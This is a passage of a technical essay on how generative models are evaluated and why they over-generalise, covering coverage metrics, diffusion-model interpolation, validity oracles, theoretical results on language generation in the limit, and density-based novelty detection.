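In a small example, the features are single numbers and k = 1. The real values are 0, 1, 10 and 11, and the generator produces 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Each real value is 1 away from its nearest neighbour, so the real spheres cover the intervals from −1 to 2 and from 9 to 12. All four samples fall inside, so precision is 1. The generated spheres have radii of 0.2 or 0.3 and together cover −0.2 to 1.2, which includes two of the four real values, so recall is 0.5. Both scores are correct for a generator that has dropped one of two modes.

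Suppose the generator produces 6 instead of 0.6. Precision falls to 0.75, as it should. But the nearest neighbour of 6 is 0.9, at a distance of 5.1, so the sphere around 6 extends from 0.9 to 11.1 and includes both 10 and 11. Recall rises to 1, although the generator still produces nothing near those values.

*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) introduced coverage as a replacement for recall. Coverage is the share of real examples whose own sphere contains at least one sample. It uses only the spheres around real examples, which a stray sample can't enlarge. But one good sample can lie inside many of these spheres, so *CADMA* (2026) pairs real examples with samples one to one and counts the largest possible number of pairs.

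| Generated values | Precision | Recall | Coverage | One-to-one coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8, 10.2, 10.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 5, 6, 10.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last row, two good samples are enough for perfect recall and perfect coverage.

### How far to trust the metrics

These faults also appear with real images. In *M3-Score*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) took 500 brain scans generated by a diffusion model and removed 80% of them at random. Recall should have fallen, but it rose from 0.086 to 0.308, because the remaining samples were further apart and had larger spheres. Coverage fell from 0.384 to 0.152.

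This affects the figures for guidance in diffusion models, where He and colleagues found that recall usually dropped by a few hundredths. Guidance removes stray samples and packs the rest closer together, and both effects shrink the spheres around the generated samples. Part of the drop may therefore come from the metric rather than from lost variety.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six metrics of sample quality and six of diversity on simple artificial distributions where the right behaviour was known. The best quality metric met 18 of 30 pass-or-fail criteria, and the two best diversity metrics, one of them coverage, each met 13. Precision met 11 and recall 9. All twelve metrics missed a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical, and scores still depended on dataset size at around 10,000 examples. They conclude that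 the metrics can help compare models but that none can establish whether a model is good in absolute terms. They acknowledge that an imperfect metric can still be useful if its users know which failures matter in their setting.

Two later metrics, from *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025), are meant to give absolute scores. They limit how much any one example can contribute and are calibrated so that a score of 0.4 matches a set with 40% good samples and 60% bad ones. The best models for CIFAR-10 scored only about 0.4, the same as such a mixture, but this doesn't mean that 60% of their images were bad.

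*CADMA* compared nine metrics in tests where the correct coverage was known. In one test, the researchers gradually moved samples from six of seven clusters into the seventh. The average error across the tests was 0.213 for recall, 0.209 for coverage, 0.035 for the calibrated coverage of Salvy and colleagues, and 0.027 for one-to-one coverage. The newer metrics are clearly better at measuring known losses of coverage. They still depend on the network that supplies the features, and the image tests cover a limited set of failures.

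Subject to those limits, the metrics support the complaint that a model can produce good samples while missing part of the data. The generated brain scans of Nishankar and colleagues are hard to tell from real ones by eye, yet they covered only 38.4% of the real scans, while a second set of real scans, from different patients, covered 97.0%. Missing types of scan may not explain the whole gap. A detector using features from the same network separated generated from real scans with an AUROC of 0.819, so the generated scans differed slightly from real ones in general, and that alone could lower coverage. *CADMA* reports more specific failures in a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, which produced too many red cars and failed to produce old-style aircraft and roosters.

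### Whether likelihood can certify a generator

The mixture example is also the best argument against judging generators by likelihood. Likelihood barely changes when 99% of the output is noise, so it cannot establish that a generator is fit to use. Even a very good score is not enough, because the best achievable score is the entropy of the source. Nobody knows that entropy for photographs, so nobody can tell whether a model is 4.61 nats short of it.

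The example is a weaker objection to training by maximum likelihood. If training could adjust the mixture weights, it would move almost all the weight to the good component, because this gains up to 4.61 nats on every image. In a real model, however, removing implausible samples competes with other changes that may gain hundreds of nats.

Theis and colleagues accept the objection. They argue that each model needs to be evaluated on its intended use, and that success in one use is poor evidence of success in another. They consider judging samples by eye appropriate when the goal is to produce images, and note that real data would at least do very well on such a test. On this view, Huszár is right about generators, but his standard should not be applied to compression or inference. A user who needs varied output still has to test for coverage separately.

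## The case for samples unlike the training data

Huszár disagrees with Theis and colleagues about how to compare a model with the distribution its training data came from, but on both views a perfect model would match that distribution. In creative work, the distribution may be only a starting point. Someone who wants a new typeface already has the old ones, so a model that only reproduced its training set would give them nothing new.

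Ordinary generalisation is enough to produce photographs that nobody has taken. The case for over-generalisation in creative work is that it makes a generator useful by producing things that the source of the training data almost never would, such as a letter from no existing alphabet.

### Digits and symbols that are not digits

Kégl, Cherti and Kazakçı (2018), in *Spurious samples in deep generative models*, asked whether a model can learn everything in a training set without also learning things outside it. They trained 187 autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, on the MNIST handwritten digits. To generate an image, they started from random pixels and applied the autoencoder repeatedly until the image stopped changing, so they counted a model as able to produce any image it rebuilt almost unchanged. They tested each model on new digits and on 91,853 handwritten mathematical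 symbols.

No model rebuilt all the digits and rejected all the symbols. The first to rebuild 99.5% of the digits also rebuilt about 30% of the symbols, and the first to reject 95% of the symbols rebuilt only about 60% of the digits. The best compromise rebuilt 95% of the digits and about 10% of the symbols. The models that rejected most symbols generated digits that were visibly less varied than real ones. The models that rebuilt many symbols generated mostly new symbols, and Kégl and colleagues suggest these models as candidates for research on generating novelty.

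They conclude that this family of models can't achieve full coverage without also producing spurious samples. The evidence comes from one kind of network, and the ability to rebuild a symbol doesn't show how often a generator would produce it.

### Which unseen combinations appear

In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) borrowed a method from experimental psychology. They fixed one feature of the training images, let the others vary, and measured that feature in the output of GANs and VAEs. Each training set had 100,000 to a million simple images, so a shortage of examples could not explain the results.

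When every training image contained six dots, the generated images contained between four and nine. In another test, the training images showed coloured discs that were either 30% or 40% red. The models most often generated discs that were about 35% red, a proportion found in no training image. When the two training values were 30% and 90%, the distribution of generated values had two separate peaks.

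The main experiment varied the number of combinations of features in the training set. The discs could have five sizes, nine horizontal positions, nine vertical positions and five proportions of red, giving 2,025 combinations, and the training sets included between 10 and 400 of them. Models trained on 10 to 20 combinations reproduced those and almost nothing else. With about 100, they generated many new combinations and still produced nearly all the old ones. Pictures of three handwritten digits gave the same pattern. Halving or doubling the number of training images made no difference, and neither did increasing the network from 3 million to 24 million parameters.

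In rendered scenes of two objects, Zhao and colleagues also restricted one pair of shapes to about a quarter of its possible colourings. When there were 16 combinations of shape and colour in all, the models seldom generated the pair in other colourings, but with 81 they generated it almost evenly in every colouring, so roughly three-quarters of its appearances were in colourings absent from the training data. The pair appeared about as often overall as it had in training.

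### Mosaics of training patches

For diffusion models, there is a mathematical account of where new images come from. The training task has an exact solution. Given training images y₁ to yₙ and a noisy image x with noise variance σ², the best prediction of the clean image is a weighted average:

D(x) = Σ wᵢ yᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

If a network performed its training task perfectly, the nearest training image would get almost all the weight in its output as the noise fell, and sampling would end at a copy of that image. Any new image therefore comes from the network's errors in that task.

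Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, worked out what this failure looks like in convolutional networks, which have two restrictions. They are local, meaning that the prediction for each pixel depends only on a patch around it. They are also equivariant, meaning that they apply the same rule at every position and so have no information about where in the image a patch lies. (In practice, the image's border gives some of this away.)

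The best prediction under both restrictions has the same form as before, but for patches. It compares the patch around each pixel with the patches at every position in the training images, then averages the central pixels of those patches, giving the closest matches the most weight. As the noise falls, the average for each pixel comes to depend on a single training patch. For distant pixels, these patches can come from different images, so the result is a mosaic of training patches.

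In the simplest example, the training set has two images, one all black and one all white, and the patches are 3 × 3 pixels. The exact solution can generate only those two images, whereas the local version can generate any black-and-white image in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it. Stripes two pixels wide qualify, because six of the nine pixels in each patch match the centre, but a single black pixel on white does not. The number of qualifying images grows exponentially with image size.

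Kamb and Ganguli measured how the patch size shrinks during sampling in trained networks, and fitted nothing else. They then gave the theory and each network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images. The median r², the share of variation in the network's image that the theory explains, was 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-predicted network on each of four sets of small images. For a network with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image, the theory's median r² was 0.77 and the copying solution's was 0.48. That network often produced a coherent object where the theory produced a patchwork.

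The theory also reproduces the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. These mistakes come from the same process that creates new images. Late in sampling, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere.

### Later tests of the theory

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) dispute the architecture's role in producing locality. They found similar locality in the best possible linear denoiser, which has no convolutions, and traced it to correlations between pixels in the training images.

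Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, argue that neither data statistics nor locality is enough to explain the samples a diffusion model generates. They trained variants of one convolutional network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. The standard version, which shrinks the image three times before enlarging it again, generated fairly realistic new faces. With four shrinking steps the network mostly copied the training set, and with two it generated distorted faces. A version with fewer channels generated less sharp faces than the standard one. Data statistics alone can't explain these differences, because the data never changed. Locality alone can't explain the loss of sharpness, because the version with fewer channels covered the same area around each pixel as the standard one.

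Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, compared several theories with a larger trained network on CIFAR-10, again from the same starting noise:

| Method | r² with the network's images |
|---|---|
| Exact solution (copies training images) | −0.14 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's patches | 0.66 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' patches | 0.69 |
| Linear filter | 0.72 |
| Niedoba and colleagues' fitted patches | 0.76 |
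| A second trained network | 0.93 |

The linear filter's score is a reason for caution about r² as a measure. Levine and Weiss prove that a linear denoiser can generate only a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of the data, so it does not represent objects. A high r² evidently depends a good deal on broad layout and colour. The patch theories explain how small convolutional networks make new images, but they explain only part of what larger networks do.

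In the last row, two different networks turn the same noise into nearly the same image. Niedoba and colleagues report that earlier work found this even for networks trained on separate parts of a dataset. The new images therefore reflect regularities in the data rather than accidents of one training run.

A sample that looks new may still be close to a copy. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) found a phase of training in which the loss on held-out data keeps falling while the samples move unusually close to training examples. Anyone who values a sample for its novelty has to compare it with the training data.

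### Samples between the modes

A diffusion model samples by following the score, the gradient of the log density of the noisy data, which equals (D(x) − x)/σ². Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, studied what happens when a network learns a smoothed version of it. The simplest case has two training points, −1 and 1, for which the exact prediction is

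D(x) = tanh(x/σ²)

At a noise variance of 0.01, this function rises from −0.76 to 0.76 as x moves from −0.01 to 0.01. It is almost a step, and sampling takes any positive x to 1 and any negative x to −1.

Networks tend to learn a score with a gentler slope than the exact one. Training does little to correct this, because at low noise nearly all the noisy examples lie close to −1 or 1, so errors in the gap barely affect the loss. The smoothed score is then too weak in the gap to carry a sample to either point. With one setting of Chen's formula, starting from a noise variance of 0.25, any x between −0.5 and 0.5 ends at twice its value, so 0.2 ends at 0.4. About 16% of samples finish between the two training points.

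Chen regards this as a simple form of creativity, since the model fills in the line between its examples instead of copying them. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) treats the same effect as a fault. The same two training points, −1 and 1, could come from a uniform distribution between them, in which case the new points are correct, or from a source that produces only those two values, in which case the new points are all errors.

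Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers from an equal mixture of three Gaussians, centred at 1, 2 and 3 with a standard deviation of 0.05. They then drew 100 million samples from the model. In that many draws, the mixture itself would produce, on average, less than one number more than six standard deviations from every centre. The model generated numbers throughout the gaps between the peaks, though fewer at greater distances from them. When they sampled with the true score instead of the learned one, the gaps stayed empty.

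The fault became rarer with more training data and with more denoising steps. Moving the third peak from 3 to 4 widened the gap and left far fewer samples in it. In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) confirmed in a similar experiment that smaller training sets give a smoother score and more samples between the peaks. Zhao and colleagues found that the amount of data made no difference, but they were counting combinations of features in images from GANs and VAEs.

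Aithal and colleagues also trained a model on pictures that could contain a triangle, a square and a pentagon, with at most one of each. About 5% of its images contained the same shape twice. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands generated some with missing or extra fingers. Aithal and colleagues attribute these errors to interpolation too, but in the network's internal features rather than between pixel values. The evidence for this is less direct than in the one-dimensional case, where the true score is known.

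### Filtering and dynamic guidance

Aithal and colleagues found that a diffusion model's successive predictions of the clean result stabilise for good samples but keep changing for samples in the gaps. Their filter measures the variance of these predictions over a range of steps and discards samples above a threshold. On the three Gaussians, it removed 95% of the bad samples and kept 98% of the good ones. On the hands, it removed 80% of the bad samples and kept 81% of the good ones. In the small set they labelled manually, 31% of the images were faulty, and filtering at those rates would reduce this to about 10%.

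Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, try to prevent the errors instead. At each sampling step, a classifier identifies the class that the partly denoised image most resembles, and the sampler steers towards that class rather than one fixed in advance. This sharpens the score between classes and leaves other variation mostly unchanged.

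| Training images | Faulty images removed by filter (discarding 10%) | Reduction with dynamic guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One type of shape per image | 12% | 74% |
| At most one of each shape | 18% | 73% |
| Hands | 9% | 45% |

The filter barely worked here, since discarding a tenth of the images at random would also remove about a tenth of the faulty ones. On the same kind of shape images, Aithal and colleagues removed 95% of the faulty images while discarding about 10% of the total. Triaridis and colleagues used only 25 denoising steps instead of 1,000, so they had fewer predictions to compare. This may explain part of the difference.

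Dynamic guidance makes samples less varied. On ImageNet it raised precision from 0.53 to 0.77 but lowered recall from 0.61 to 0.52, and some classes appeared too often. The gain in quality was smaller for Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the share of images that 18 people judged faulty fell from 52.7% to 45.3%.

Bhosale and colleagues report that dynamic guidance caused mode collapse in their tests. Their alternative penalises an overly smooth score during training and removes up to about a quarter of the faulty samples. They note that probability taken from faulty samples must go to either valid new samples or near-copies of the training data, so they measure both.

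### Invention or error

Dynamic guidance requires someone to choose the classes. Triaridis and colleagues explain that blending two skin tones gives a realistic new hand, while blending two finger positions can give a hand with six fingers. The smoothing is the same in both cases, and only knowledge of hands shows which result is realistic.

The training data often can't show whether a missing combination is impossible or just wasn't collected. Black swans, for example, are common in Australia, but Zhao and colleagues give swans, which "are not black", as a case where a model should keep to the combinations it has seen.

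The value of samples unlike the training data also depends on their use. A type designer might want the invented symbols of Kégl and colleagues, but the same symbols would spoil a set of artificial digits for training a postcode reader. An illustrator who looks through fifty sketches and keeps one loses little if the other 49 are bad. When the output is used directly, nobody makes that selection, and a doctor looking at a reconstructed scan may be unable to tell which details the model invented. Programs can check some formal requirements, such as whether generated code compiles.

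## The case for a hard validity requirement

A program that doesn't compile is useless, even if it looks like code. For output of this kind, some researchers set a pass-or-fail requirement for each sample. Validity is the share of samples that pass, and the goal is to get it close to 100%. A sample can pass without resembling real data, since a program that nobody would write may still compile. But a higher likelihood doesn't make up for an invalid sample.

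Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, trace invalid output to model error, where the true source of the data lies outside the class of models that the developer is fitting. They argue that real examples alone can't correct this. In one of their illustrations, a collection combines poems by four-year-olds with papers from a leading mathematics journal. A model could learn to imitate the style of the papers, but it couldn't learn from the collection that its own proofs were wrong.

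### A rectangle that covers too much

Their simplest example fits a rectangle to data from an L-shaped region. The possible outputs are the cells of a 10 × 10 grid, and the data come uniformly from the 19 cells in the bottom row and left-hand column, which are the only valid outputs. Each model in the class is a uniform distribution over the cells of some rectangle. The maximum-likelihood rectangle must contain every cell in the data, and only the whole grid does, so 81% of the fitted model's samples are invalid.

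Hanneke and colleagues measure coverage with a capped loss, the average over real data of

min(M, −ln q(x))

The cap M lets a model give zero probability to some real examples at a limited cost, where forward KL would be infinite. With M = 10, the options compare as follows:

| Model | Valid samples | Source cells covered | Capped loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | 19% | 19 of 19 | 4.6 |
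| One full row | 100% | 10 of 19 | 5.9 |
| Exactly the 19 cells | 100% | 19 of 19 | 2.9 |

The whole grid beats the row if we judge only by loss. The third model is the best on every measure but is not a rectangle.

We can't make this choice from the data alone, because the same 19 cells could come from a source for which all 100 are valid. Hanneke and colleagues therefore give the learner an invalidity oracle, which reports whether an output is invalid. For mathematical formulas, a LaTeX compiler could do this. The learner must find a model whose share of invalid output is at most ε₂ and whose loss is at most ε₁ above that of the best fully valid model in the class. Hanneke and colleagues also assume that the source never produces anything invalid.

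Checking that a finished model meets a validity limit is easy, but finding a model that meets it can be much harder. If more than 1% of a model's output were invalid, the chance of drawing 459 valid samples in a row would be below 1%. Checking a limit of one in a million with the same confidence takes about 4.6 million samples.

### The cost of staying inside the model class

Learning theorists call a learner proper if it has to return a model from the class, and improper if it can return any distribution. Hanneke and colleagues show the difference with a source that always outputs 0. Each model in the class outputs 0 half the time and its own number the other half. The only valid outputs are 0 and one hidden number. A proper learner has to search for the hidden number, so the number of queries it needs grows in proportion to the number of candidates, while an improper learner can output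 0 every time.

Their theorem shows that rectangles in many dimensions have the same problem. Each output is like a row of d switches, and the source turns on one at random. A useful model lets some switches vary freely and keeps the rest off. One third of the switches form a secret safe set, and an output is invalid if at least d/6 switches are on and any of them is outside that set. The best valid model lets exactly the safe switches vary, which covers a third of the source.

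A learner can't learn anything about the safe set from real examples, because they never combine switches. It learns little more from the oracle, which accepts every output with fewer than d/6 switches on and rejects every output with more than d/3. Between those limits, a rejection rules out at most one member of an exponentially large family of possible safe sets. A proper learner whose coverage must come within 1/(2d) of the best therefore needs exponentially many queries in d, even if up to a quarter of its output may be invalid. The family in the proof has e^(d/216) members, which is about 100 for 1,000 switches and 10²⁰ for 10,000.

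An improper learner avoids this with the following procedure:

1. Find the model in the class that best fits the real examples while giving zero probability to every output already known to be invalid.
2. Draw samples from it and ask the oracle about each one.
3. If all are valid, return the model. Otherwise, add the invalid ones to the list and start again.
4. If this fails for a set number of rounds, choose one of the models tried so far at random. Keep a sample from it only if some later model could also have produced it, and otherwise output a known valid example.

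The filter in the last step works because later models avoid the invalid outputs found earlier, so an output that two models share is rarely invalid. It also reduces coverage only slightly. A real example fails the filter only if the chosen model was the last one to cover it, so with R rounds the average loss of coverage is at most 1/R.

The number of queries grows in proportion to M² ln|Q| / (ε₁² ε₂), where |Q| is the number of models in the class. Cutting the permitted share of invalid output by a factor of ten therefore takes ten times as many queries. The theorem assumes a bounded loss. The algorithm's running time also depends on a routine that solves the first step, which may be hard for a neural network.

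### When validity is cheaper

In *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024) point out that the exponential result depends on every model putting much of its mass where the source has none. They prove that if the class contains the source and the source is fully valid, maximum likelihood needs no queries. The number of real examples required grows with ln|Q| / min(ε₁², ε₂), where ε₁ now limits the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the source give to the same event.

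Putting probability on invalid outputs lowers the likelihood of real data. If a perfect model moves 1% of its probability to invalid outputs, the likelihood of 1,000 real examples is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Maximum likelihood therefore favours the source distribution if it is among the candidate models. If it isn't, a model that puts 1% of its probability on invalid outputs can still be favoured because it fits the real data better elsewhere.

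To obtain a guarantee on the log-loss itself, Rittler and Chaudhuri also mix a small amount of uniform noise into the fitted model, so that no real example has zero density. The method therefore over-generalises on purpose, but keeps invalid output within the permitted share. The guarantee also requires upper and lower bounds on each model's density wherever it is above zero.

Their other result covers sources outside the class, provided the valid region belongs to a family of limited complexity. Complexity is measured by the family's VC dimension D, the largest number of points that its regions can divide in every possible way. The learner fits a model, estimates the valid region from queries, and restricts the model to that estimate. If at least a fixed share of every low-loss model's output is already valid, the number of queries grows roughly as D/ε₂.

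### Generating from an unknown language

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) removed both the oracle and the probabilities. It describes a game in which an adversary and a generator both know a countable, possibly infinite list of candidate languages, each of which can be any infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly chooses one candidate, K, and reveals its strings one at a time. It can use any order and repeat strings, as long as every string in K eventually appears. After each one, the generator outputs a string that the adversary has not yet shown. The generator can check whether a string belongs to any given candidate, but nobody tells it whether its outputs belong to K. It succeeds if, from some point on, every output is a new string from K.

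Numbers can stand in for strings. If the candidates are sequences with equal steps and the adversary has shown 4 and 10, then 16, 22 and 28 must also belong to K. The generator can keep adding 6 forever without determining where K starts or whether it has other members between these numbers.

Identifying the true language K is much harder than generating from it. Gold showed in 1967 that no method can eventually identify it in general, even for simple families such as the regular languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is possible for every countable list of infinite languages.

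In their method, a candidate is critical if it contains all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier candidate on the list that also contains them. Each critical candidate therefore lies inside the previous one. K eventually becomes critical and stays so, because the adversary must eventually show a string that rules out each earlier candidate that doesn't contain K. From then on, every critical candidate further down the list lies inside K. The generator examines more of the list at each step and always draws from the last critical candidate it has found, so it eventually produces only valid strings.

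However, these sets can become very narrow. Suppose the first candidate, A, contains all the positive integers, and the candidates after it are B₁, B₂ and so on, where B_m contains the numbers from 1 to m and all multiples of 2^m. For example, B₃ contains 1, 2, 3, 8, 16, 24 and so on. K is A, and the adversary shows 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on. Once it has shown the numbers up to m, the last critical candidate is B_m, and the smallest new number in it is 2^m. The generator therefore outputs only powers of 2, which are all valid but include just 19 of the first million integers. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) says that, in terms of language models, the guarantee rules out hallucination in the long run but not mode collapse.

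If the list is finite, a number of examples fixed in advance is enough for valid generation. Infinite lists have no such number in general, and the generator can never determine whether it has made its last mistake.

### Hallucination against mode collapse

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) asks whether a generator can produce only valid strings and still be able to produce every unseen string of the target language K. Reverse KL would be infinite if the generator could produce even one invalid string, and forward KL would be infinite if it missed even one valid string.

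The list of A and the B_m shows why both can be impossible together. The adversary shows numbers from B_m until the generator confines its output to B_m. The generator must eventually do this, because B_m could be the true language. The adversary then moves to a B with a larger m that contains everything shown so far, reveals the smaller numbers it had left out, and waits again. If this goes on forever, the adversary reveals every positive integer, so the true language is A, but the generator has confined its output to a thin part of A infinitely often.

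The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues also applies to random examples. It assumes that the source gives positive probability to every string in K and none to any other, that no method can identify K from such a list, and that a program can decide whether the trained generator could ever produce a given string. The last condition holds for any system that generates text one token at a time. Under these assumptions, no training method makes the generator's range match the unseen part of K with probability approaching 1. If the generator may leave out part of K, the probability of failure can fall exponentially with the number of examples, for every countable list.

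Kalavasis and colleagues also proved that negative examples remove the conflict. If the training data include labelled strings from outside K, full validity and full breadth are both achievable in the limit for every countable list.

### Covering half of the language

Requiring a generator to produce every string in K is very demanding. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, instead put the strings of K in a fixed order and measure the share of the first N that the generator ever produces. The lower density is the lowest value that this share keeps returning to or approaching as N grows. No generator can guarantee a lower density above 1/2, even if it knows K, because the adversary can always take the first string that neither side has used.

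Earlier work proved that an eventually valid generator can guarantee its output a lower density of at least 1/8 in the target language K, and *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) raised this to 1/2, the maximum possible. Both results hold for every countable list of infinite languages and put no limit on computation. The later paper also covers an adversary that only ever reveals part of K. If that part has lower density α in K, the generator can still guarantee α/2.

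In the example with A and the B_m, a generator can gain breadth by making one guess from A each time a new example rules out the smallest B_m that was still possible. If the true language is one of the B_m, this happens only finitely often, so the generator makes finitely many mistakes. If the true language is A, the guesses continue forever, and on the sequence 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 the generator produces nearly every number before the adversary shows it.

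These densities count all the output of an endless run during which the generator keeps learning. A deployed model is more like a single step of that run, and the result for a single step is weaker. Suppose a generator names a candidate at each step and eventually names only candidates inside K. For some lists, it must return infinitely often to candidates that make up an ever smaller share of K.

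Allowing a small rate of error forever doesn't help with countable lists of languages, because a generator can already achieve the best possible density on them with finitely many errors. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, found that it does help with uncountable collections. For every error rate above zero, they constructed a collection that a generator can handle at that rate but at no lower one. These cases are remote from practice, because any list of languages defined by grammars or programs is countable.

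### Holes in the coverage

A set can have a high density and still have large gaps. Suppose we remove the numbers from 2^k to 2^k + k from the positive integers, for every k from 1 upwards. Only 209 of the first million numbers are missing, and the remaining set still has lower density 1, but the gaps grow without limit. If nearby numbers represented texts on related subjects, whole subjects would be missing.

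In *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2026) therefore measure the share of each large interval that the generator covers. They prove that for some countable lists, every eventually valid generator must leave arbitrarily large regions of K almost uncovered.

Their follow-up, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), determines exactly how much local coverage is possible. A chain of nested candidates divides K into layers, each made up of the strings in one candidate but not in the next narrower one. The adversary starts with the narrowest candidate, which forces the generator to stay inside it. When the adversary shows the first string from the next layer, the generator learns that the layer is safe, but has already lost that string. From a layer with m strings in an interval it can therefore secure at most m/2, rounded down.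 For an interval of 12 strings, this gives:

| Layers in the interval | Most the generator can secure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 12 strings | 6 | 1/2 |
| 6 layers of 2 | 6 | 1/2 |
| 4 layers of 3 | 4 | 1/3 |
| 12 layers of 1 | 0 | 0 |

How the layers divide the interval matters more than how many there are. When strings lie along a line, the best guarantee for a language can be any value from 0 to 1/2, depending on the list of languages, and a single generator achieves this best guarantee for every language on the list.

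When strings lie in two or more dimensions, as they do in language models' vector representations, there may be no single best generator. Kleinberg and Wei constructed a list with one special language for which some generator guarantees 1/4, while another generator guarantees 1/2 for all the other languages. But if a single generator guarantees x for the special language and y for the rest, x + y can't exceed 1/2, so its designer has to decide which languages matter more. These results assume a countable list, a generator that is eventually valid for every language on it, and the least favourable order of examples.

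### Compilers, simulators and proof checkers

The generator in the game gets no feedback on whether its output was valid, but a programmer can check generated code with a compiler. The simplest way to use a checker is to draw samples until one passes. With the whole-grid model, this takes about five draws on average, and the accepted samples follow the source distribution exactly, which no rectangle can do on its own. When a checker is available, over-generalisation is therefore often preferable to mode dropping, because a filter can remove invalid outputs but can't add valid ones that the model never produces.

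This becomes impractical when valid output is rare. In the example with switches, the smallest box that contains all the data is the set of all combinations, and with 100 switches only about one in a trillion of them is valid. Valid text also becomes rarer as length increases. At an average of one fatal mistake per thousand words, only about one in 22,000 ten-thousand-word texts passes.

Developers can also use the checker during training. Rewarding a language model for answers that pass an automatic test provides the kind of negative evidence that makes breadth possible in the theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues. But the theorem assumes enough labelled strings to rule out every wrong candidate, which a finite training run does not guarantee.

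A checker enforces only the requirement it tests. A compiler accepts programs that compute the wrong answer, a simulator can omit part of the physics, and a proof checker can't verify that a formal statement expresses what its author meant. To test whether a program's output is correct, developers sometimes compare several independent implementations. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) warns that this measures agreement rather than correctness, since the implementations may share a hidden defect. Most ordinary prose has no checker, so developers rely on human judgement or on imitating human writing.

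The choice of requirement also affects coverage. Hanneke and colleagues discuss a neural network that generated Wikipedia markup with links to pages that don't exist. If such links count as invalid, the model may learn to repeat only links it has already seen, whereas accepting them means it can learn what people plausibly link to.

### Worst cases and natural data

One objection is that nobody trains a model on data arranged by an adversary. The hard examples are artificial, and Rittler and Chaudhuri show that the exponential lower bound does not hold under other assumptions. None of these theorems measures how much breadth a real model has to give up.

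The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues shows that full validity and full breadth conflict even when the data are random. But under that theorem, a generator fails if it has any chance of producing an invalid string. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) studies a more forgiving version, in which the strings have a fixed length, the examples are drawn uniformly from all the valid strings, and the true language belongs to a known class. The generator's distribution must be within ε of the source in total variation, so at most a share ε of its output is invalid and it misses at most a share ε of the source. Real examples are then enough to achieve both aims, and the number needed depends on the VC dimension of the class.

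Computation can still be an obstacle. Under a cryptographic assumption about digital signatures, there are classes of languages for which provably no efficient method can learn to generate, even though it is easy both to find a language that fits labelled examples and to sample from a known language.

Models also produce invalid output without an adversary. For example, diffusion models trained on random examples generate samples in the gaps between peaks in the data distribution. Experiments have to determine how much breadth a real model loses as it becomes more valid, and the results so far vary by task. In the tests by Karouzos and colleagues, the lost variety was mostly among wrong answers on programming problems but mostly among correct answers on mathematics problems.

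## The case for density as a detector, and the experiments against it

Engineers wanted to catch unfamiliar inputs long before generative models could produce a convincing photograph.

In industry, it was hard to show that a trained neural network would stay reliable in routine use. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) identified one likely source of errors as input that differed significantly from the training data. Bishop proposed fitting a density p(x) to the training inputs and distrusting the network wherever that density is low. He demonstrated this on the monitoring of oil flow in multiphase pipelines, which carry oil together with gas or water.

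A classifier can't make this check by itself. Jordan and Bishop (1996), in *Neural Networks*, split the joint distribution of an input x and its label t into two parts:

p(x, t) = p(t | x) p(x)

A classifier models only p(t | x), the probability of each label for a given input, and these probabilities sum to 1 however strange the input is. Suppose two equally common classes of numbers follow Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −1 and 1. A perfect classifier gives the number 1 an 88% chance of belonging to the right-hand class. It gives the number 10 a chance of more than 99.9999%, although 10 is nine standard deviations from the nearer centre. The density p(x) is about 4 × 10¹⁷ times lower at 10 than at 1, so it can be used to detect that 10 is unusual, which the classifier's probabilities don't show.

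Jordan and Bishop describe a breast cancer screening system that works this way. Its density model learns only from normal mammograms, so nobody has to collect examples of every abnormality in advance. An experienced clinician then examines any region of a new image where the density is low.

### Why low density should indicate an unfamiliar input

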